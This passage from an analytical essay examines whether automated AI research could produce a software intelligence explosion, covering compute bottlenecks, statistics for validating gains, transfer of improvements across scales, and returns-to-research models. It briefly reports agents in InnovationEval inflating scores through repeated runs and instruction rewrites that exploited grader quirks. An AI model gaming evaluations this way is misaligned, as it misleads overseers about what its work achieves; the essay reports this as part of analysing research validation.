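The first version could also be wrong if laboratories bought more compute because investors offered them money or because larger models kept turning out better, and chips just happened to get cheaper at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

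Laboratories' continued buying of compute is a separate argument against a very low $\sigma$ for raw compute. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, so if compute and researchers were strong complements, researchers would have become the bottleneck long ago and extra compute would have been nearly useless. The argument is much weaker for near-frontier experiments, because the number of these per researcher may not have grown at all.

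The choice of version matters a lot if AI systems eventually replace human researchers and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. With $\sigma$ above 1, progress in Whitfill and Wu's model accelerates on fixed hardware whenever $r$, the returns to research, is above 1. With $\sigma=1$ and equal weights, $r$ has to be above 2. With $\sigma$ below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to produce the same acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even with $\sigma$ below 1, AI labour could speed up research a great deal before reaching the limit set by computing power.

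### Can laboratories get by with less compute?

In Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson argue that researchers with fixed hardware would find ways around that limit. Their simplest argument is that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power that experiments need. If somebody finds a way to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments on models that good.

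Whitfill and Wu reply to this in their second version. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the laboratory train a better model with all its compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for ten tests, each a tenth the size of its largest run. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, it can run twenty tests at the old level of capability. But if new ideas have to work at the level of its new best model, each test needs twice the effective compute, and the laboratory can still run only ten.

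So the disagreement is about whether the experiments researchers need grow along with frontier models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that such growth would prevent a software intelligence explosion, but that it is unclear whether the experiments do grow this way.

How far computing power limits the rate probably depends on the kind of improvement. A faster kernel gives the same result with less computing time, so engineers can mostly check it without training a large model. A new architecture is much more likely to need large tests. Eth and Davidson expect research to shift towards prompts, fine-tuning and the software around a model, where experiments need relatively little compute. If research shifts in this way, agents could make rapid progress on improvements that take little compute to test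 and leave much of the rest undiscovered.

Eth and Davidson also suggest running smaller experiments and extrapolating. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, better extrapolation raises $x$. A fixed $x$, however large, doesn't affect their conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, $x$ keeps rising, and the same chips provide a growing number of useful experiments.

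The GPT-4 example shows that researchers can predict how a known method will perform at a larger scale. This is encouraging, but it is harder to predict whether a new method will become useful at that scale. Several small runs can reveal an advantage that grows smoothly with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. They reveal little about a method like training for reasoning, which probably helps small models very little.

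Abundant AI labour could also get more from each experiment. Besides choosing experiments better, agents could check for bugs before a run starts, watch it constantly, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare the result with every earlier one. These savings seem very plausible, because human researchers don't have time to do all of this for every run. But the savings are limited by how much is currently wasted. If half of all experiments fail because of avoidable mistakes, eliminating them would double the number of useful experiments, but only once. Some savings also conflict with the need to repeat runs to confirm small gains.

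Eth and Davidson's most speculative suggestion is that AI researchers might abandon machine learning for systems they design explicitly, with little or no training. That would remove most of the need for experiments, but people tried to build AI this way for decades with limited success. Eth and Davidson concede that even if workarounds succeed, progress might be slower than it would be with more chips.

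A shortage of experiments may also be hard to predict. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the fraction of AI's potential contribution that passes evaluation and reaches the next generation of systems. Burtsev notes that this fraction can change as research speeds up, because experimental capacity and human review may become bottlenecks. Agents that are very useful while a laboratory has spare experimental capacity could therefore become much less useful when they produce ideas faster than it can test them.

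If computing power for experiments stayed fixed, the discovery of new architectures and pretraining methods would probably slow considerably, but there would still be a lot of room for improvements that take less compute to find. We don't have good enough evidence to say whether the slowdown would stop an acceleration.

### How to measure the limit

Labour and compute grew together in the historical data, so better evidence would have to come from varying them separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and measure how much progress the teams make.

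Such a trial would be expensive, so they suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

But we would learn little about $\sigma$ from doubling an input. With equal weights, twice the labour multiplies effort by 1.33 at $\sigma=0.5$, by 1.41 at $\sigma=1$ and by 1.46 at $\sigma=2$. Research results are so noisy that a trial would need a huge number of teams to detect such small differences, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be that precise. With a hundred times the labour, the factors are 2, 10 and 30. A company can give a team a hundred times as many AI agents, but not a hundred times as many people, so AI labour is better suited to this experiment as well as cheaper.

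The trial would also have to vary the size of experiments. If every team worked only with small models, the result might show that labour replaces compute very well, but we wouldn't know whether the teams' discoveries worked at the frontier. A company could give every team the same total compute, let only some run large experiments, and then test each team's best methods in full-sized runs. If the teams restricted to small experiments did nearly as well as the others, that would be strong evidence that researchers can do without most near-frontier experiments.

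## How far does checking results limit the rate?

Before a laboratory builds a change into an expensive model, it has to check whether a better score in one experiment was luck, whether anyone tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, whether the gain holds in larger models and on other tasks, and whether the score measures what the laboratory wants. AI agents can produce candidates much faster than laboratories can answer these questions, so checking could limit the rate of discovery.

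### Telling a gain from luck

Training the same model twice with different random numbers gives two different scores, so researchers compare averages over several runs. Suppose a new method is better by $d$ standard deviations, where the standard deviation describes how much the score varies between identical runs. Each method then needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

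| Gain, in standard deviations | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.25 | About 250 |

An improvement half as large takes four times as many runs to check and adds half as much progress, so each unit of progress takes eight times as many runs. If researchers find the large improvements first, the runs needed per unit of progress will grow much faster than the gains shrink.

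Testing small changes together can take far fewer runs. Confirming a single change that improves results by a tenth of a standard deviation takes nearly 1,600 runs per method, but if the gains from ten such changes add up, 16 runs per method are enough to confirm the total. Karpathy did roughly this when he applied autoresearch's 20 or so changes to a larger model all at once. However, some changes in a successful bundle may be useless or even harmful.

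Researchers often make far too few runs to confirm that a new method is better. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 171 published results for methods that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts and other instructions. The new method led its closest rival by a median of 3.4 percentage points, a lead that would take between 5 and 23 runs per method to confirm, depending on the benchmark. Only six of the results were averaged over more than one run, and none included an estimate of the variation. On the noisiest benchmark, running each of four methods once would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

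### Picking the luckiest result

Luck is a bigger problem when an agent tries many changes and keeps the best. If 100 changes have no effect and their scores are normally distributed, the best will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. The best of 700 will look about 3.1 better, and a researcher who forgot about the other 699 would think luck had only a one in 1,000 chance of producing a score that good.

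Usually some changes do help. Let $t$ be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects and $e$ that of the noise. If both are normal, the best-looking change keeps on average only a fraction

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+e^2}$$

of its measured lead over the average change. With $t=1$ point, $e=2$ points and 100 tries, the best change looks 5.6 points better than average but is really only 1.1 points better.

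*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much scores are inflated when the same questions are used to select and score a system. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, they were 1 to 5 points higher.

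Selection can also make the wrong search method look better. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares random search with a method that learns from earlier candidates, both looking for better reward functions for reinforcement learning. The learning method's best candidate scored 0.707, and random search's best scored 0.610. When the researchers retested three finalists from each method with new random numbers, the scores of all three from the learning method fell and those of all three from random search rose. Random search then had the higher best score, 0.632 against 0.596. Selection explains the falls but not the rises, which may have come from the particular random numbers used.

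The standard remedy is to run the finalists again and ignore their first scores, because luck in the first run does not carry over to the next. Suppose a laboratory keeps the top 20 of 700 changes and already knows the baseline's average score precisely. Confirming a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 32 runs per finalist, or 640 in total, which nearly doubles the number of runs in the search. Confirming a gain of two standard deviations takes only two runs per finalist, or 40 in total.

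Some useless changes will still pass. Suppose 20 of 700 changes really work, and the laboratory uses a test that passes 80% of real improvements and 5% of useless changes. Sixteen real improvements pass, along with 34 useless changes. If only two of the 700 work, fewer than two real improvements pass, along with about 35 useless changes. With a test that passes only 0.1% of useless changes, about 70% of the changes that pass would be real improvements, but this test takes around 2.5 times as many runs per change. Because real improvements are also ten times rarer, each confirmed discovery takes about 25 times as many runs as in the first case.

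Rules that require less testing let more mistakes through. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations and accepts a smaller one only if a second run also beats the current best. If the current best's recorded score is accurate, a useless change passes about 26% of the time, compared with 50% if the agents accepted any apparent gain. The agents build on every accepted change, so a mistake also distorts later comparisons.

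Stricter rules do not necessarily give better results. Hu and Tang tried several, and none reliably beat keeping the highest-scoring version over a whole series of rewrites, possibly because a version with a lucky score is already hard to replace.

### Tuning the old method

Repeating runs doesn't help if the comparison is unfair. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) investigated claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Many of these claims relied on a baseline with badly chosen settings. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the baseline's step size made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer no better than AdamW could have appeared to double the speed if its own step size was well chosen.

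Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives by changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data. Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair because the best settings differ. Lion, for example, worked best with about six times as much weight decay as AdamW. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW.

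They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the steps get smaller. Agents that save compute by stopping unpromising runs early could therefore discard the better method.

Small errors in tuning matter because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute about $1/\alpha$ times as large. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05. At that value, a baseline whose loss is 2% too high could make a new method appear to save about 40% of the compute.

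### Does the gain survive elsewhere?

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), the best-known early test of transfer, compared more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase with the same training settings. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Many of those that did were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that codebase.

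Poor tuning could have hidden some gains, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the design's first result, and the best still had a higher loss than the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. The test seems to have filtered well, since the changes that passed included SwiGLU and a simpler rescaling step, both now standard in language models.

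Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But even if all 19 were useless, there would be a 62% chance ($1-0.95^{19}$) of at least one passing a test at the 5% level. Only two passed a stricter test that corrects for this, and one of them then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

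That result makes the other four look a little worse than they are. If all 19 changes were useless, we would expect at most about one to beat the baseline by that much, so several of the six are probably real but small improvements. One of the six is squared ReLU, which the Primer search had found. But Zhao and colleagues estimated the standard deviation from only three runs, so their estimate could easily be too low.

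At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that trained successfully beat the baseline, but they ranked in a very different order than on the small model. The researchers trained the baseline only once at that size, so an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were. The small model was probably useful for identifying changes that help, but not for choosing the best of them.

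Researchers also disagree about how well Muon's gains transfer to larger models. Wen and colleagues found that its advantage over AdamW fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters, with no improvement on benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues found an advantage of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the step size and shrinkage correctly for each model size. With the wrong adjustments, it quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues had predicted the best settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter model from smaller ones, and a full search at that size confirmed the prediction only for AdamW. Muon may therefore have had worse settings, but two careful teams still reached different conclusions about one of the most studied recent discoveries in the field.

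There is less evidence about whether the results of automated search transfer. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a search for good training data using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Recipes that did well on that model usually remained competitive at 7 billion parameters, but a six-point gap between two of them shrank to 0.1 points. A laboratory that dropped the weaker recipe after the small test would have lost one that performed about as well on the larger model.

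At least one result on transfer to other tasks is encouraging. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that carried out all of a model's training after pretraining, in 104 hours and for about $12,000. Their version scored 67.3 on the tests used during development, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own release. On tests the agents had not used, their version scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9, so the agents had evidently not just learned to pass the development tests. But they were matching a level that people had already reached, and the 0.3-point lead on the unused tests may well be noise.

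### When the score measures the wrong thing

A large, repeatable gain can still be worthless if it comes from a flaw in the test, and more runs only increase confidence in the false result. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest reported gains from rewriting agents' instructions and found that adding a single sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

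Pretraining loss can also mislead. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual calculation of attention scores with a simpler one. The resulting model's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy on benchmarks was 16 points lower. An agent that considered only the loss might have accepted the change as nearly harmless, especially if the change saved computing time.

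### Why cheaply checked improvements run out first

Timing a faster kernel takes seconds, and checking a method for running a finished model with less compute requires tests on several tasks but no new training. Checking a change to the architecture or to pretraining requires training new models. Zhao and colleagues used eight chips for about 16 hours to train each 1.2-billion-parameter model, and 16 chips for about three days to train each larger one. Scores varied little between runs, so three runs per method would often have been enough to detect an improvement like those they found. At the larger size, comparing a single change with a baseline would still take six runs, or about 6,900 chip-hours.

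The compute needed for each test affects where agents should search. Suppose testing a kernel takes one GPU-hour and testing an architecture takes 1,000, a successful architecture is worth 50 times as much as a successful kernel, and both tests initially have the same chance of success. Kernel tests then return 20 times as much expected value per GPU-hour. If their chance of success falls in proportion to the improvements remaining, agents should keep working on kernels until they have found 95% of the available kernel improvements.

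Progress could therefore slow sharply once the easily checked improvements run out. New chips and architectures would partly replenish them because they need new kernels. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems might become very good at optimizing research benchmarks without improving much at broader tasks. AI systems get the most practice at benchmark work because it can be scored easily and automatically.

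### Can AI do the checking?

Some researchers think judging ideas is the harder part of automating research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the difficulty was validation, since AI systems can easily generate lots of ideas but have to separate the good ones from the bad. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

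Two out of 25 is not many, but the interviewers asked open questions, so the others did not necessarily disagree. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. The interviews also took place before most of the recent experiments with agents.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI judges could choose the better of two sets of instructions for an agent. The judges were right 45% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. Choosing by the score from one actual attempt was right only 50% of the time, so the main problem was probably that the differences were too small to detect with so little evidence. AI models did much better at predicting the scores of machine learning experiments in TasteVal. They can probably reject many bad ideas without testing them, but detecting small gains still requires repeated runs.

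Agents are well suited to much of the remaining work, such as tuning a baseline, repeating runs and trying a method in someone else's code. These tasks are tedious but well defined, and people often skip them. Agents could also learn more from each run by comparing methods on identical test questions. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.75, confirming a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 16 pairs of runs instead of 63. Pairing works well for variation caused by the choice of questions, but less well for variation in training, because changing the method can change the whole course of a run.

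The agents in InnovationEval inflated their scores with repeated runs, so a laboratory would want a separate checker and tests that the searching agents can't see. People may still have to decide what the tests should measure. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, an AI agent flagged instructions that might be exploiting a test, and the researchers checked each by hand.

Automation of this kind could remove most of the human labour from checking, and for kernels that labour might be nearly the whole cost. Checking a pretraining method would still require paying for the training runs and waiting for them to finish. More agents can check more methods in parallel, but they can't make a three-day training run end sooner. A method meant for the largest models may need a final test that lasts months.

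## How fast could automated researchers use up the stock?

Suppose the undiscovered algorithms could together make AI training 1,000 times as efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the rate in the 2024 estimate for language models, researchers would find them all in $\ln 1000/\ln 3\approx 6.3$ years. Automated researchers who worked ten times as fast would take about 0.6 years. If the algorithms could instead make training a trillion times as efficient, finding them all would take about 25 years at the current pace and 2.5 years at ten times that pace.

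Both calculations assume a steady percentage rate. Rising difficulty would slow the researchers down, but better algorithms could speed up the research by making it possible to run more AI researchers. Estimates of how long the stock would last depend mostly on which effect is stronger.

### Difficulty and feedback

Take the fishing-out equation with no duplicated effort ($\lambda=1$), and let $g$ be the growth rate of efficiency at the start. A workforce of fixed size needs

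$$t=\frac{r}{g}\left(G^{1/r}-1\right)$$

years to multiply efficiency by $G$. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets the chips run twice as many of them. The time becomes

$$t=\frac{1-G^{-(1-1/r)}}{g\,(1-1/r)}$$

or simply $\ln G/g$ when $r=1$. The table gives both times for a 1,000-fold gain.

| $r$ | Fixed workforce, starting at 3x a year | Fixed workforce, starting ten times as fast | AI workforce that grows with efficiency, starting ten times as fast |
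|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12,300 years | 1,230 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 909 years | 91 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.4 | 176 years | 18 years | 3.3 months |
| 2 | 56 years | 5.6 years | 2.1 months |

The times for a fixed workforce look absurd because nobody has ever tried to improve AI for decades without adding people or chips, but they show how much the past rate of progress depended on growing effort. At most of these values of $r$, a single tenfold increase in researchers would not use up the stock quickly, but a workforce that keeps growing would.

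### When AI does all the research

In Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do every part of AI research while hardware stayed fixed. In 2025 they estimated that the compute used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do all the research might be very slow. If each copy took thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

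Eth and Davidson guess that software, which they think doubles in efficiency about every six months, would at first double every month or two. Whether it then sped up further depends on $r$. With hardware fixed, research effort is proportional to $A$, so the fishing-out equation gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ if $\lambda>\beta$, or equivalently if $r=\lambda/\beta>1$. This is the usual condition for a software intelligence explosion. It assumes that training and inference efficiency improve together.

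Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. Suppose the next doublings take 6 papers and then 18. Two researchers write the 6 papers in three months, and four researchers write the 18 in four and a half, so progress slows down. If the next doublings take only 3 papers and then 4.5, they last 1.5 months and just over one month. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The returns to research, $r$, are about 0.6 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one.

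Progress can be very fast even while it is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and $r=0.7$, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would grow roughly 30-fold in ten months. A 1,000-fold gain requires ten doublings, and the last five would take another three and a half years. With $r=3$, all ten would take about 80 days.

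So an $r$ above 1 matters much more for a large stock than for a small one. AI researchers could use up a few doublings within months even if their progress slowed from the first day.

### Ceilings and training time

No real process can produce infinitely many doublings, so in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the feedback with a limit on how far software can improve. According to Tadepalli, they used values of $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

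A ceiling can end the acceleration long before the stock runs out. Suppose $r$ starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, reaching zero at the ceiling. After a sixth of the doublings, $r$ drops below 1 and progress stops accelerating. If the ceiling is 10 doublings away, progress accelerates for fewer than two of them. If the ceiling is 40 doublings away, or about twelve orders of magnitude, progress accelerates until software is about 100 times as efficient.

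The ceiling is also one of the least certain numbers in the simulation. In a reply to a reader, a co-author said the team had interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond the brain's and asked reviewers to check the guesses. He accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulation's range, and that widening the range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

Training takes time too. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the generation time as the time needed to go once round the feedback loop. It explains that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months and successive generations improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, efficiency is 1,024 times as high,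 but it never becomes infinite.

For a finite stock, the number of generations needed matters more than whether growth could become infinite. If each of those four generations took six months, the 1,000-fold gain would take two years, however many AI researchers were available. Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms would also shorten training runs, but developers would have to choose between faster cycles and a bigger improvement per cycle. Developers could avoid the wait only for improvements that need no retraining, such as faster kernels or better software around a model.

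The same Forethought paper also points out that if $A$ measures only efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, since each AI researcher stays as capable as before. Developers could also use some of the effort to make the researchers smarter. The standard model could therefore underestimate how quickly they would find ideas that ordinary researchers can't reach.

### The 15% threshold

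AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI now raises the effort that goes into the next one. They multiply three quantities and get a self-sustaining acceleration if

$$r\times\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}\times\varepsilon_{\text{research}}>1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ is the elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability.

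They use $r = 1$ because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power all seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A regression of that index on training compute gives an elasticity of 6.5 when capability is the exponential of the score, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep progress going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which takes an increase of about 15% per point. A larger increase would make progress accelerate.

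They estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clearly established benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which gives $\ln 4/16\approx0.09$ per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they add that research effort rises by less than labour productivity because labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third and $\sigma=1$, fourfold productivity raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

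However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would have averaged 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on $r$. It is 31% if $r=0.5$ and about 8% if $r=2$, the top of the plausible range, where the 9% estimate would meet it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself for now but is getting stronger. That seems fair, although the evidence is also consistent with a much weaker loop or one already close to self-sustaining.

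They also describe another way to estimate the strength of the loop, using company spending. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by how much one point of capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older data put the relative worth of capability at 0.15 to 0.3, so AI researchers would have to account for between half and all of research spending for the loop to reach the 15% threshold. Companies don't publish that share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference suggests it is rising.

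### Capability and efficiency as separate limits

Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI's share of research tasks kept growing. In his model, capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. Progress can accelerate only if both grow, because greater capability alone spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more tasks, and with greater efficiency alone, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do.

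He therefore calculates separate returns for each:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Progress accelerates without limit only if both are above 1. The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\nu$, divided by that of research effort, $g_R$. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an estimated $r_E$ of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

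He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, a growth rate of $g_h=1.93$ a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to software ($s=0.46$) and the rest to computing power. He also estimates how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer ($k=1.31$). At that value, doubling the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

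With $\sigma=0.61$, the capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of cumulative research then cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, for example from 50% to 20%. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, only the capability returns in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. No simulation with a rate in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

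That rate combines four sources that disagree widely. Prices of running open models imply that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would make $r_E$ about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues' results, excluding gains that depend on larger training runs, imply growth of only 9% a year, which would make $r_E$ about 0.1. Tadepalli gives the first estimate half of the weight and the second a sixth. An explosion on fixed hardware could not use larger training runs, so the low estimate arguably deserves more weight. However, the time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which suggests that progress at small scale has been much faster than 9% a year.

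The capability estimate is also weakly supported, because the value of $k$ comes from only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, and METR's tasks are better defined than most research. Using the lowest value Tadepalli considers, 0.52, would lower the capability returns to 1.4. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so progress could stall even if both returns were above 1.

### Why the models give different answers

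| Model | Who does the research | What acceleration requires | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI only | $r$ above 1 | About 0.5 to 2 on fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI only, with a ceiling on software | $r$ above 1 and room to improve | 60% chance of three years' progress in under one |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People with today's AI | 15% more research effort per capability point | 9% |
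| Tadepalli | People and AI, with AI's share growing | Efficiency and capability returns both above 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 |

These results are more compatible than they look, because they mostly concern different stages of automation. In Eth and Davidson's model, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it currently raises effort by only about 50% ($2^{0.09\times6.5}$). With an effect of that size, $r$ would have to be above 1.7 for progress to accelerate on its own. As AI took over more of the research, the value required would fall towards 1. The loop could therefore be too weak today but strong enough under full automation.

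Tadepalli's condition describes where the process ends up after a very long time. It can hold while progress is still slowing, and we can't use it to predict what year an acceleration would start.

All four estimates hold hardware fixed. In practice, more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could produce an acceleration even where better algorithms alone would not. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so progress would not have to come from software alone. But building chips takes much longer than copying a model, so this loop is slower.

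### Activity and discovery

AI companies now publish many figures about how much AI helps their own research, but few of these figures measure how quickly anyone finds better algorithms. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divides the work into engineering (such as writing code and running training) and research, and acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The best-known internal figures are about engineering. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024.

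The amount of code written is a poor measure of discovery, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. One guess published by Redwood Research is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic has since tried to measure a wider range of work. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. By its count, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

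That is a remarkable change in who does the work over six months, but it doesn't measure how much faster the field improves. In Tadepalli's model, fully automating 26% of research tasks could raise research output at most 2.2-fold, even with unlimited AI labour.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days while people direct the research. This is likewise evidence about which tasks agents can do. To estimate a rate of discovery from it, we would need to know how often those tasks led to better algorithms and how many of those discoveries people would have made anyway.

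| Measure | Reported value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude at Anthropic | About 80% | Activity |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8x since 2024 | Activity |
| Self-reported productivity | 1.4x to 2x in METR's survey; 4x at Anthropic | Opinions about labour |
| Research decisions where Claude did better than people | 64%, up from 50% for models from 2025 | Judgment |
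| Research and development that Claude leads | 26%, up from under 1% | Who does the work |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 15 points a year | Progress from all causes |
| Compute needed for a fixed result | Usually a fall of 3x or more a year | Discovery, including better data |

Only the last measure comes close to what the models need, and companies don't publish it for their newest systems. An index can rise because training runs get larger, and the number of agents or experiments is an input to discovery, like the number of researchers.

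### The pace so far

Progress in AI capabilities sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, which was too early for automated research to be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, ten months before the release of Claude Code. In Epoch AI's later figures, which run to September 2026, the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so there is no sign of another lasting acceleration.

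Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, seemed at first to be an exception. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's own version of the index grew 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. Because the estimate more than doubles when the starting model changes, it isn't a reliable measure of the trend.

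The same post suggests that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, in which case the jump might not last. It also mentions that the writer Ramez Naam adjusted the company's data to match public scores and found a less impressive gain, though the adjustment may contain errors.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Individual engineers could still have become much more productive, but estimates differ on how much such gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as staff working about 40 times faster and argues that about five times faster would be enough. It puts the equivalent figure from the AI Futures Project's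 model at around eight times.

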